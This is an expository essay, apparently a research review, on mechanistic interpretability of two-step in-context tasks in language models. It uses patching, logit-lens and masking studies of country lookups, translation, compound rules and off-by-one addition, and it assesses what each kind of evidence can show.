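The heads produced similar vectors for two prompts about the same country, even if one paired landmarks with calling codes and the other paired cities with capitals. Prompts about different countries gave vectors with a cosine similarity of around 0.2. So the heads discard most of what distinguishes one Italian place from another, and most of what the prompt asks about it. This is good evidence that they represent the country, though this comparison covers only two countries and the swaps are stronger evidence.

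A two-step model also needs something that registers what to look up. To find it, Hong and colleagues patched between prompts that differed only in the target. Both prompts listed the same landmarks, one with capitals and the other with calling codes. Since the query and its country were the same in both, heads that carry the country had nothing to contribute. The heads with the largest effects here were mostly in deeper layers. Their outputs grouped by target and hardly responded to the country, the query or the kind of source. (Limits on time and computing power meant that they ran this search for one combination only.)

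As a control, Hong and colleagues shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that the prompts contained sources and capitals, or sources and calling codes, but no rule connecting them. The output-type heads produced nearly the same vectors as on the intact prompts. The researchers take this as confirmation that the heads represent the kind of output, which seems right. The heads seem to encode only that the answers are capitals. They don't encode an instruction like "find the capital of this country", since the shuffled prompts contain none.

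The MLP blocks mattered less, at least at the last position. Their scores were well below those of the best attention heads, and the blocks that did score came after layer 24. They too grouped prompts mainly by kind of output. This is a little surprising if one expects MLPs to retrieve stored facts, because some part of the model has to map Switzerland to Bern. The measure's blind spot may partly explain this, since an MLP that looked up the answer would hold 41 in the alternative run and could not help produce Bern. But such an MLP should also hold quite different values for Rome and Madrid, and the similarity maps mostly show a difference between capitals and codes.

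### Companies instead of countries

Hong and colleagues also built a smaller dataset in which the bridge is one of 36 well-known companies. The sources are products and founders, and the targets are founders and headquarters cities. They removed products whose names contain the company's name, which ruled out most banks and credit cards. The prompts were limited to 16 demonstrations because of limited computing power. The model's accuracy was 73.5% from product to founder, 80.7% from product to headquarters, and 88.6% from founder to headquarters.

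The swaps worked here too, but less cleanly. They required six pairs of heads, including both pairs from the geography experiments, and each pair alone separated the companies less clearly than the layer-24 pair separates countries. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the facts being more obscure. The same four heads appear in both sets of experiments, which suggests that they handle intermediate entities more generally, not just geographic ones.

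However, the design of these swaps is weaker. In one of them, the alternative prompt asks for the founder of a product and the normal prompt asks for the headquarters that goes with a founder. If the alternative query is Windows and the patch moves the answer towards Redmond, the heads might have carried Microsoft. But they might equally have carried Bill Gates, the answer to the alternative prompt. Since the normal prompt takes founders as input, the model could then have reached Redmond through a direct link from founders to cities. The other swap, from founder → product to product → headquarters, has the same problem. So do two of the geography swaps, including the one in the last row of the table above, which patch activations from prompts that ask for capitals into prompts that pair cities with calling codes. The heads might have carried the capital, Bern, and the model could then have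 used a direct link from that city to 41. The other geography swaps avoid this problem because the answer to the alternative prompt is never the kind of input that the normal prompt takes.

### A sum instead of a chain

A more serious alternative explanation also applies to the geography results. The layer-24 heads could directly raise the logits of everything associated with Switzerland, including Bern, Zurich and 41, rather than passing Switzerland to a later step. The output-type heads could independently raise the logits of all capitals. The model would then answer Bern because it is the only word that gets both increases, even though no component looks up the capital of Switzerland.

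The table shows this with invented numbers for the patched run, in which the country heads carry Switzerland and the demonstrations have capitals as answers. For simplicity, 41 counts as one token.

| Word | Added by the country heads | Added by the output-type heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Beijing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Paris | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Zurich | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 41 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

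The type-corrected answer comes first with or without a chain, so this result doesn't distinguish the two cases, however well the swap between tasks works.

Models do recall some facts in roughly this way. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in the open model Pythia-2.8b. The residual stream is a sum and its conversion to logits is approximately linear, so they could calculate how much each component directly adds to the logit of each word. This technique, called direct logit attribution, also let them split an attention head's output by the tokens it attends to.

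They found heads that attend to the subject and raise the scores of words related to it, whichever fact the prompt is about. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some head still significantly raises the score of "basketball". One head in layer 17 raises the scores of several facts about a country together, such as its name, currency and cities. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as a long list of countries, without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right kind. Each of these contributions is usually too weak or too unspecific to determine the answer alone, but they overlap on the correct word.

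Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 in every case. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, though no step tests for divisibility by 6. They speculate that models tend to use such sums because the sums need fewer sequential steps.

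The components in Gemma match this picture fairly closely. Like the subject heads, the layer-24 heads respond to the country regardless of the question in the prompt. The output-type heads resemble the relation heads in that they respond to the kind of answer regardless of the query. The minor role of the MLPs also fits. Since the output-type heads behave the same way when the demonstrations contain no rule, it is natural to describe them as promoting all capitals.

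Hong and colleagues considered a related objection, that the alternative run might already contain the capital alongside the calling code, so patching would inject Bern directly. To test this, they measured the model's confidence in answers that match the right country but are of the wrong kind, such as a calling code when the prompt asks for a capital. That confidence was negligible, which they take as evidence against the objection.

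This check doesn't rule out a sum, because a sum would also produce negligible confidence. If the prompt behind the invented table had asked for calling codes, 41 would have had a total of 11 and Bern a total of 5. That difference of 6 in logits would make Bern about 400 times less likely than 41. The country heads would still add as much to Bern as before, so Bern's final probability doesn't show whether a head contributes to it.

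The choice of score has a similar effect. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier work that compared the logits of Mary and John after sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". That comparison measures how the model picks the right name but not how it settles on a name at all, since anything that raises both names equally cancels out. Comparing Beijing with Bern also cancels out the preference for capitals. Hong and colleagues partly make up for this by searching separately for output-type heads, but they measure the choice of output type and the choice of the specific answer in separate experiments, and the sum and chain explanations differ in how those two combine.

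One could test that directly. Write s(w; c, t) for the logit of word w when the patched heads carry country c and the demonstrations ask for target t. In a sum, the country and the target contribute separately:

s(w; c, t) = a(w, c) + r(w, t)

Changing the country from China to Switzerland then raises the logit of Bern by a(Bern, Switzerland) − a(Bern, China), which doesn't depend on the target t. The patch should therefore raise Bern's logit equally in prompts for capitals and prompts for calling codes. In a chain, it should raise Bern's logit a lot in prompts for capitals but hardly at all in prompts for calling codes, where the model would be looking up a different fact. The experiment needs the same patches as before, and only has to track Bern's logit in prompts where Bern is the wrong kind of answer. Rescaling inside the model makes the prediction of an equal increase approximate, but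 the two hypotheses' predictions differ enough that this shouldn't matter much.

There are some reasons to doubt a pure sum. Pythia-2.8b is about a tenth the size of Gemma-2-27B, and Chughtai and colleagues found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Their prompts also name the relation, whereas the model has to infer it from the geography prompts. When Todd and colleagues replaced their vector for mapping countries to capitals with one that merely favoured the same words, much of the effect disappeared, so something later in that model was using the original vector to carry out the task.

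The calling codes are probably the best argument for a chain. Patches from capital prompts put the right code first about 60% of the time. For a sum to explain this, the country heads would have to raise the digit 4 whenever the query is a Swiss place, even in prompts about capitals. That is harder to believe than a head raising Bern and Zurich together.

A mixture of the two seems most likely, where the country heads directly support Swiss words to some extent and later layers also use the country. Either way, the heads carry a representation of the country that is largely independent of the specific place, which a memorised link from Shanghai to Beijing would not require. It is still uncertain whether finding the capital is a separate operation on that representation.

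### Swapping the concept and the language in translation

Translation is a useful comparison, with the meaning of a word as the "country" and the language of the answer as the "target". In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on 200 pairs of prompts, each prompt containing five demonstrations. In a pair, the alternative prompt might translate "book" from German to Italian and the normal prompt "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time.

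| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, the original answer |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the patch changes the language but not the concept. So the last position already holds the output language by layer 12, while the concept arrives only around layer 16. The remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, never appeared, because by the time the last position holds the concept, it also holds the language, and copying the whole vector moves both.

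Dumas and colleagues got the missing combination by patching a different position. They replaced the residual stream at the last token of the word to be translated, from a given layer upwards, and left the end of the prompt alone. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered "book" in Chinese with high probability. After layer 15, the last position no longer draws on that word, so the patch comes too late to change the answer.

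This could still mean that the model holds the German word for "book" and translates it from German to Chinese. To rule that out, they averaged the activations for the same concept over five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and patched in the average. The model translated the average better than the single-language version. If it needed a word in a specific language, mixing five languages should have left it unable to translate. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement doesn't come just from reducing noise. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B showed the same improvement.

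Averaging tests abstraction more directly than a similarity map does, since the model has to use what the inputs have in common. A comparable geography experiment would average the layer-24 output over EPFL, Zurich and the Matterhorn and check whether the model still answers Bern.

The objection about sums of logits applies here as well. If one set of components raised the logits of "book" in every language and another raised those of all Chinese words, the Chinese word for "book" would get the highest logit. Dumas and colleagues also describe a sum, writing the representation of a word as a concept vector plus a language vector. But that sum is inside the residual stream, where later layers can still read the two vectors and combine them in any way, whereas no further step follows a sum of logits.

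Another of their experiments is harder to explain by adding up logits. When they patched the averaged concept into a prompt that asks for definitions, the model defined the concept. Its definitions scored about as well as the ones it wrote when prompted normally, or better, on an automatic measure of similarity to reference definitions. Favouring words related to books might produce the first word of a definition, but the model has to keep using the concept to write a whole sentence.

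The two studies found different orders. In Llama's translations, the output language comes before the concept, whereas in Gemma the heads for the country are mostly earlier than the heads for the kind of output. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall in multilingual models that also found the opposite order from theirs. So the order may depend on whether the task is translation or factual recall, and is probably not a general feature of how models combine two pieces of information.

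### How much the patches can establish

The results of the translation experiments depend heavily on where the patch is applied. Hong and colleagues patch only at the last token, so their experiments can detect the country once it reaches that token but can't show where the model computed it. Chughtai and colleagues describe earlier evidence that early MLPs add many known facts about a subject at the subject's own tokens, before the model has processed the question. If that happens here, Switzerland would already be represented at the EPFL tokens, and the layer-24 heads would be moving it to the last token. Hong and colleagues call these "bridge-resolving heads", which may be too strong a name for heads that move the country without computing it.

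Patching only at the last token also hides most of what happens in the demonstrations. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how the smaller Gemma-2 2B assembles task information in five in-context tasks. The model first processes the individual examples, starting in the lower layers, and then combines the results. A patch at the last token can capture the combined result, but it can't show whether the model also computed a country for each demonstration, which would be a natural way to infer that the rule uses countries as an intermediate concept.

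Hong and colleagues also tried multiplying the patched activations by a constant between 1.5 and 4. In some experiments this made the predicted answer rank higher, and a factor of around 2 usually worked best. In others it made little difference. When they patched activations from university–capital prompts into city–calling-code prompts, the predicted answer came first about 50% of the time at a factor of 2 and slightly above 40% at a factor of 4. For landmark–calling-code prompts, results got worse beyond 1.5.

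A stronger patch works better, which suggests that other signals in the model still favor the original answer. Other heads may still carry China, or a direct link from Shanghai may still support Beijing, and doubling the signal for Switzerland helps to outweigh them. But the model may never produce a doubled activation on its own, so a swap that needs doubling is weaker evidence of how the model normally works. The unscaled results are more reliable, and in those the predicted capital was outside the top ten in roughly a third of cases.

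A successful swap also doesn't show how much the model depends on the heads in question. Deleting the representation and then restoring it would test this. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind on a shared subspace of the residual stream, a limited set of directions that the model uses across contexts. Removing the subspace significantly lowered performance, and restoring it in corrupted runs brought performance back. This is evidence that in-context inference depends on structured representations in the middle layers, although the experiment tested a general subspace and not a particular intermediate concept such as a country.

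Finally, a patch may change more than the concept it targets. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) studies steering rather than patching, and its main result is that steering one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings where the features occupied separate parts of the representation and barely interacted. So finding one set of heads for the country and another for the kind of output doesn't guarantee that a patch to the country heads changes only the country. For example, replacing China with Switzerland might also make the model more likely to answer in German, and a score based only on Beijing and Bern wouldn't show this.

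## Are the two steps of a task learned and carried out in order?

The swaps in Gemma and Llama suggest that a model can hold a country or a concept separately from what the prompt asks about it. They are less informative about order, although a two-step computation has one: the model needs China before it can look up Beijing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked for this order directly. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied questions about singers and their mothers.)

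They claim that a model learns the two steps of a task at different depths, and that it carries them out one after the other, from earlier layers to later ones. "Learns" here means that the model picks up the rule from the demonstrations while it processes the prompt.

The claim that the steps are learned in order is about the task latent, and the claim that they are carried out in order is about the intermediate concept. A model could learn two rules at different depths and still apply them in a single operation. Of the paper's three methods, only the logit lens tests for the intermediate concept.

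### Fifteen two-step tasks

In one of the tasks, the model has to give the antonym of a word and capitalise it. For the query "fast", the answer is "Slow" and the intermediate concept is "slow". Yang and colleagues built 15 such tasks:

- recall something, then change its case (five tasks, such as a country's capital in lower case)
- pick an item from a list, then recall something about it (four tasks, such as the capital of the last country)
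- pick the last item from a list, then give its first letter or put it in capitals (two tasks)
- recall something, then translate it into French or Spanish (four tasks)

They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt had five demonstrations.

For every query, they tracked the correct answer and the two answers that result from doing only one of the steps. When the task is to give the opposite of "fast" and capitalize it, the three answers are "Slow", "slow" and "Fast". When the task is to name the capital of the last country in the list "Italy, Russia, France", they are "Paris", "France" and "Rome".

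Six of the tasks start from a list that already contains the intermediate concept, so the other nine are better tests of whether a model computes something that isn't in the prompt.

### Cutting off the demonstrations

*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) introduced layer-from context-masking, the method used to find the layer at which a model learns a rule.

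1. Choose a layer and run the model normally up to that point.
2. From that layer onwards, block all attention to the demonstrations. Attention heads convert scores for earlier tokens into weights with a softmax, so setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero.
3. Let the remaining layers produce an answer. The residual stream at the query still holds whatever it picked up before the block.
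4. Repeat for every layer.

If the model performs the task even though the mask starts at layer 15, the query had picked up the rule by then.

Sia and colleagues used this method on translation between English and French, with five examples per prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, translation quality jumped from almost nothing to almost its maximum as they moved the start of the mask up by a few layers. It levelled off at around layer 16 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English, and masking the examples beyond that point made almost no difference. When they masked the query instead, as a control, quality rose much later and more slowly. So the early plateau is specific to the examples and doesn't mean that the later layers can work without the prompt altogether.

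A two-step task also has a partial answer to track. The invented percentages in this table show how often a model would give each answer if it learned the antonym rule before the capitalisation rule, or if it learned "capitalised antonym" as a single rule.

| Mask starts at layer | Two parts: "slow" | Two parts: "Slow" | One piece: "slow" | One piece: "Slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
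| 12 | 60% | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| 16 | 30% | 55% | 3% | 60% |
| 24 | 3% | 90% | 2% | 90% |

The curve for "Slow" rises whether the model learns the rule in two parts or all at once. If the model learns to give the antonym before it learns to capitalise it, the curve for "slow" also rises, then falls and crosses the curve for "Slow". This wouldn't happen if the model learned the rule all at once, because there would be no stage at which it knew to give the antonym but not to capitalise it.

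Yang and colleagues found crossing curves of this kind, which they describe as an X-shape. They say their tasks made the pattern easier to find because the two steps are very different, such as recalling a fact and changing its case. With more similar steps, the curves might overlap too much to separate.

### A half-finished answer or a half-learned task?

Suppose the mask starts at layer 12 and the model answers "slow". This shows that the model had picked up the antonym rule by layer 12, but not that it had already worked out "slow" and would have capitalised it next. The mask blocks only the demonstrations, so all the layers above 12 still run, and the model may well have worked out "slow" later, for example at layer 20.

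So the model may have learned only half the task. A person who heard "write the opposite" but missed "with a capital letter" would write "slow". We still wouldn't know whether they would think of "slow" first and then capitalise it if they had heard both instructions.

In the list tasks, a model that has picked up "give the capital" but not "use the last item" might answer Rome for the list "Italy, Russia, France". That answer wouldn't be evidence that the model normally computes Rome before Paris. A partial answer under masking therefore need not be a stage of the full computation, even when, like "slow", it is an answer that a two-step computation would produce along the way.

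Models also give half-finished answers without any masking. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested 12 models on tasks marked by symbols, where an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the two words". The prompts included demonstrations of each task alone and of the two combined. When a query called for both operations, the models often performed only one, and they gave just the opposites more often when the prompt had more demonstrations of opposites. The most natural explanation is that they matched the query to the wrong demonstrations.

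Independent evidence also suggests that models take in a task gradually. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) extracted task vectors from successive layers and found that they became more accurate through an early stage of the network, as the model drew more information from the demonstrations. Interrupting this process would leave the model with an incomplete rule.

I would therefore read the crossing curves as evidence about how a model takes in the task.

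 They still matter, because they suggest that the rule has parts, where a model could have stored "capitalised antonym" as a single relation.

### Masking the constraints in longer instructions

Yang and colleagues also applied the mask to TRACE, a benchmark from *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) that tests whether models can follow many requirements at once. Its test set has 1,042 realistic instructions, with an average of nearly five constraints each. A typical instruction asks the model to introduce Beijing in JSON format without giving opinions.

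Yang and colleagues took 69 prompts from this set that each contained three kinds of constraint: what to include, the format, and the tone and style. They ran the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and masked only the constraints, so the model always had access to the main request. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then scored how well each answer met each constraint, from 0 to 10.

The format score rose sharply when the mask started between layers 17 and 20, while the scores for inclusion and for tone and style rose more smoothly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns different kinds of constraint at different depths.

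At most, this replicates the claim about learning. Format and tone aren't steps in a chain, since neither takes the other's result as input, so there is no intermediate concept to find. The prompts also state the constraints outright, so the model doesn't have to infer them from demonstrations. Part of the contrast may also come from the scoring. JSON is either valid or invalid, while tone can be partly right, so we would expect a sharper jump for format even if the model learned both constraints at the same rate.

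### Moving one rule out of the pair

If a model represents the antonym rule as a separate part of the task, researchers should be able to extract that part and use it in another task. Yang and colleagues test this with cross-task patching, which resembles the task-vector experiments described earlier.

1. Run the model on demonstrations of the two-step task, such as "fast" to "Slow", and save the residual stream at the last position.
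2. Run it on a query for only one of the steps, without demonstrations. For the antonym step, the query might be "big".
3. Insert the saved activation and see whether the model answers "small".

The score, which they call subtask vector strength, compares the patch with what the model can do when it sees the single step itself:

strength = accuracy on the step with the patch / accuracy on the step when its own demonstrations supply the rule

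For the antonym step in the running example, Llama-3.1-8B has a strength of 0.92. If the model got 75% of antonyms right from antonym demonstrations (an invented figure), it would get 0.92 × 75% = 69% right with the patch. A strength slightly above 1 means the patch worked a little better than the reference.

These are the values for Llama-3.1-8B.

| First step → second step | Strength of first step | Strength of second step |
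|---|---|---|
| Antonym → capitalised | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Synonym → capitalised | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Country's capital → lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Landmark's country → lower case | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Product's company → lower case | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Last item → country's capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last item → landmark's country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| The adjective → antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| The adjective → synonym | 0.29 | 0.99 |
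| Last item → first letter | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Last item → capitals | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Antonym → French | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Antonym → Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Landmark's country → French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Landmark's country → Spanish | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.66 for this model, and the 30 values in the table average 0.60. Neither average is typical of the individual values, because in every row one step has a strength of at least 0.88 and the other has at most 0.49. So the patch usually transfers one rule well and the other poorly.

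Some of the high values also provide almost no evidence that the model holds the second rule separately. In one task, the model must name the capital of the last country in a list. The query for the second step alone is a single country, which is equivalent to a one-item list. A patch that carried the entire two-step rule, with no separable parts, would therefore still produce the right capital. The same problem affects the other tasks that start from a list, whose second-step values are 0.94 to 1.01.

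The other nine tasks are more informative, particularly those with translation. If the patch from the antonym–French task carried the whole rule, the model would wrongly answer a query for an English antonym in French. A strength of 0.92 means that the antonym rule can work without the translation rule.

Translation and changes of case transfer much less well from these nine tasks, with strengths between 0.01 and 0.49. The order of learning might explain this. If the model learns the antonym rule first, the activation at some layers encodes only that rule. At later layers, where the activation also encodes the translation rule, a patch would carry both rules and give the wrong answer to a plain translation query.

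The test words may explain the lowest values. Yang and colleagues tested translation on general vocabulary, but the demonstrations in the landmark tasks contain only country names. The model could have inferred the rule "give the country's French name", which doesn't help translate "window".

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) similarly reports that function vectors cover only a limited part of a task, especially when the task combines unrelated subtasks. A vector from one position may not contain all the information the model has about a two-part rule.

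The pattern also varies between models. In Mistral-7B, the antonym–capitalisation task gives strengths of 0.26 and 0.35, so neither rule transfers well. For the antonym–Spanish task, Mistral's strengths are 0.35 for antonyms and 0.69 for translation, roughly the reverse of those for Llama-3.1-8B. If the order of learning explains the values for Llama, Mistral either learns these rules in a different order or stores them differently.

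*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) trains one vector for antonyms and another for English-to-French translation, then adds them to get a vector for the combined task. With this summed vector, the model performed the combined task competitively, though not as well as with a vector trained on the combination. But a sum is the same in either order, so this result can't show which step the model carries out first, or whether it carries out separate steps at all.

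### Reading the intermediate answer

Yang and colleagues tested whether the steps run in sequence by applying the logit lens to 500 prompts for each of the 15 tasks, with no masking or patching. They decoded the residual stream and the output of each attention and MLP block at every layer, and recorded the average reciprocal rank of the correct answer and the two partial answers.

They found that the intermediate answer ranks highest in the middle layers and that the final answer overtakes it later. For instance, when the task is to give a country's capital in lower case, "Paris" should peak before "paris" does. This is the order we would expect if the model computes the answer in two steps. The evidence comes from ordinary runs, so it avoids the problem of the half-learned task.

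However, this shows only that one can decode the concept, which is the weakest kind of evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

So "slow" could peak in the middle layers without any later step using it. It might be a first guess that the model later replaces. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe such a process, which they call "Guess-then-Refine". They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, because the plain logit lens can be unreliable at early layers. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions. The model had revised about 80% of those guesses by the last layer.

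The word "slow" isn't that kind of filler word, so this result doesn't explain the peak directly. But antonyms are usually written in lower case, and a model might favour "slow" until the information about capital letters takes effect. In a chain, the model makes "Slow" out of "slow". If the model instead guesses and refines, it could reach "Slow" from the query and the full rule, and "slow" would just be its earlier guess. Both processes produce the same crossing curves under the logit lens.

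The consistency of the result across tasks is also somewhat surprising, since Khandelwal and Pavlick found tasks with no decodable intermediate at all.

### Swaps that test the order

To tell a chain from a revised guess, researchers have to change the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this in Llama 3 (3B) with tasks very similar to those of Yang and colleagues. Suppose one prompt asks for antonyms in Spanish and ends in "fast", so the answer is "lento". Another asks for antonyms in German and ends in "hot", so the intermediate answer is "cold" and the final answer is "kalt". Khandelwal and Pavlick took the activation from the German run in which "cold" was most visible and patched it into the Spanish run. If the model works in a chain, it should then answer "frío", the Spanish for "cold".

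Averaged over many words, the effects on the four possible answers were as follows.

| Answer in the example | Change in score |
|---|---|
| "lento" (original word, Spanish) | −0.95 |
| "langsam" (original word, German) | −0.40 |
| "frío" (patched word, Spanish) | +0.20 |
| "kalt" (patched word, German) | +0.24 |

The predicted answer became more likely, which suggests that later layers use the intermediate. But its increase was much smaller than the original answer's decrease, so the patch disrupted the computation more than it redirected it. "Kalt" also became more likely, which means that the activation also carried either the finished German answer or the request for German. The result is therefore some evidence, though fairly weak, that the model carries out the two steps in order.

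*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) provides stronger causal evidence for an order, using a different kind of task. Tao, Chen and Liu gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether one follows from the other. The demonstrations used the labels "true" and "false" in some prompts and arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog" in others. They hypothesized that a model first works out the answer and then converts it into whatever label the demonstrations call for.

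They took the residual stream at the last token of a run whose answer was "true" and patched it into a run that used the arbitrary labels and had the answer "dog". If the two stages are separate, a patch between them should produce "cat". These are the results for Gemma-7B.

| Layer of the patch | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog", the original answer |
| 18–20 | "cat", the predicted answer (at least 70% of cases for nearly all sets of labels) |
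| 21–27 | increasingly "true", the answer copied from the other run |

With only two labels, a patch that just confused the model could produce "cat" about half the time, so 70% is weaker evidence than it would be for capitals. Still, the order of the three ranges fits a model that first forms an answer and then finds the word for it. Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and in tasks on sentiment and news topics.

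The objection about sums of logits, which complicated the geography swaps, is much weaker here. A head that carries Switzerland might always raise the score of Bern because the two appear together in training text. But only the demonstrations connect "true" with "cat", so a fixed boost from one to the other is very unlikely. The later layers have to take the answer from one run and apply the labels of the other.

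Putting an answer into the required words is quite similar to capitalising or translating "slow", so a model may well handle those steps in the same order. Rewording an answer is less similar to looking up a country's capital, where the second step needs a new fact.

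## How does a model add an unfamiliar second step?

Putting an answer into the required words is familiar to a language model. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) instead chose a second step that contradicts what models learn in training. After "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the model should answer 7. They call the task off-by-one addition because the natural way to do it is to work out the ordinary sum and then add 1.

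The main finding is that a small set of attention heads supplies the "+1", and without these heads the model goes back to ordinary addition. This is some of the best causal evidence for a separate second step. The experiments provide much less evidence about the first step, in which the model would have to compute 6.

### Why a wrong sum is a good test

Few texts contain "3+3=7", so a model that answers 7 is very unlikely to have memorised the whole rule, though it has learned both parts well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses similar reasoning to test addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, where memorised sums often give the wrong answer.

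A model could also get the right answer by copying it from a demonstration, so Ye and colleagues made sure that the query's answer never appeared as the answer to an earlier sum. This precaution seems to have been worthwhile, because Gemma-2 (9B) and Mistral (7B) did better when they could copy the answer.

Some one-step solutions remain possible. The model could treat "+" as a new operation that returns a+b+1, or it could turn 3+3 into 4+3 before adding. Either would give 7 without producing 6. A model can also score well without having learned the rule. Ye and colleagues trained a small transformer on a mixture of ordinary addition and off-by-two addition, and it scored 76% on off-by-one addition, which it had never seen. It did badly on both tasks it was trained on, so it was apparently averaging the two.

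### What six models do

Ye and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-2, Mistral, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Phi-4). They used 100 test prompts, with numbers up to 999 and up to 32 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, every model got better at off-by-one addition and gave the ordinary sum less often. Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B) were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations. In slides for ICLR, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) show Llama-3 completing "2+2=" with 5 after one demonstration, "1+1=3".

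Most of the work on mechanisms uses Gemma-2 (9B) and single-digit numbers. Ye and colleagues chose single digits for simplicity, and Gemma partly because it does well on them, although it does worse on longer numbers. To save computing power, they searched for the relevant heads using prompts with four demonstrations, then ran most of the later tests with 16. Gemma's accuracy was 33% with four demonstrations and 86% with 16, so it usually got the task wrong on the prompts used for the search. Such a search can still find heads that push towards 7, but it could miss heads that matter only with more demonstrations.

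### Patching one path at a time

When ordinary activation patching changes a head's output, the change affects all later computation. If the model's answer changes, the head may have affected it directly or through another head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate these effects. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They first found the heads that write the name to the output, then the heads that determine which name those heads attend to.

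Ye and colleagues apply the method to off-by-one addition like this:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and on the off-by-one prompt, "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Save the activations from both.
2. In the off-by-one run, replace the output of one head with its output from the ordinary run.
3. Let this change reach only a chosen target, which may be the final logits or one of the inputs of a later head.
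4. Keep the rest of the off-by-one run as it was up to the target, let the model finish, and measure how far the answer has moved from 7 back to 6.

A score of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and −100% means the difference between the logits of 6 and 7 returned to its value in the ordinary run. With the logits as the target, ten of Gemma's 672 heads had an effect of more than 2%. The largest effect Ye and colleagues report, −27%, is for head 7 in layer 39. They then used some of these ten heads as targets, found eight more that feed into them, and sorted all 18 into three groups.

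| Group | Number | Layers | What the heads attend to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | At each demonstrated answer, the "=" just before it | Register the gap between the expected and the shown answer |
| Function induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | At the last "=", the answers in the demonstrations | Carry "+1" to the query |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | The current token and a marker at the start of the text | Settle the final output |

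### Following 3+3 through the circuit

The name "function induction" comes from induction heads, a common mechanism for copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this mechanism continues a sequence such as "A, B, …, A" with B. A head in one layer records at B that the previous token was A. When A appears again, a head in a later layer uses this record to find B and predict it.

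Ye and colleagues propose that the heads in Gemma do something similar, but retrieve a change to the answer instead of a token. They explain how this works for the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" as follows.

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers draft the answer 2.
2. The next token turns out to be 3. There, the previous-token heads look back at the "=", where the draft is, and register that the answer is 1 higher than expected. The same happens with 4 and 5 in the next demonstration.
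3. At the last "=", the early layers draft 6.
4. The function induction heads look back from the last "=" to the 3 and the 5, pick up the registered differences, and write "+1" at the current position.
5. The consolidation heads weigh 6 against 7, and the model answers 7.

This account of what the heads carry is a hypothesis, and some parts have better support than others. Ablating the previous-token heads almost completely restores ordinary addition, so they are clearly important. But when Ye and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs into a different prompt, the outputs raised the score of the number one lower as well as the number one higher. Ye and colleagues suspect that this happened because they averaged the outputs and moved them to another task. It is fairly clear that these heads signal a discrepancy, but less clear that they signal its direction until someone tests that explanation.

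The six function induction heads also can't all get their information the way the account describes. One of them is in layer 25, but the earliest previous-token head on the list is in layer 29. Information in a transformer only flows from earlier layers to later ones, so the layer 25 head must have another source.

The role of the consolidation heads is the least certain. Together they favour 6 over 7, opposing the function induction heads. Ye and colleagues say they don't really know why these heads exist. Wang and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lowered the score of the correct name, and speculated that this hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

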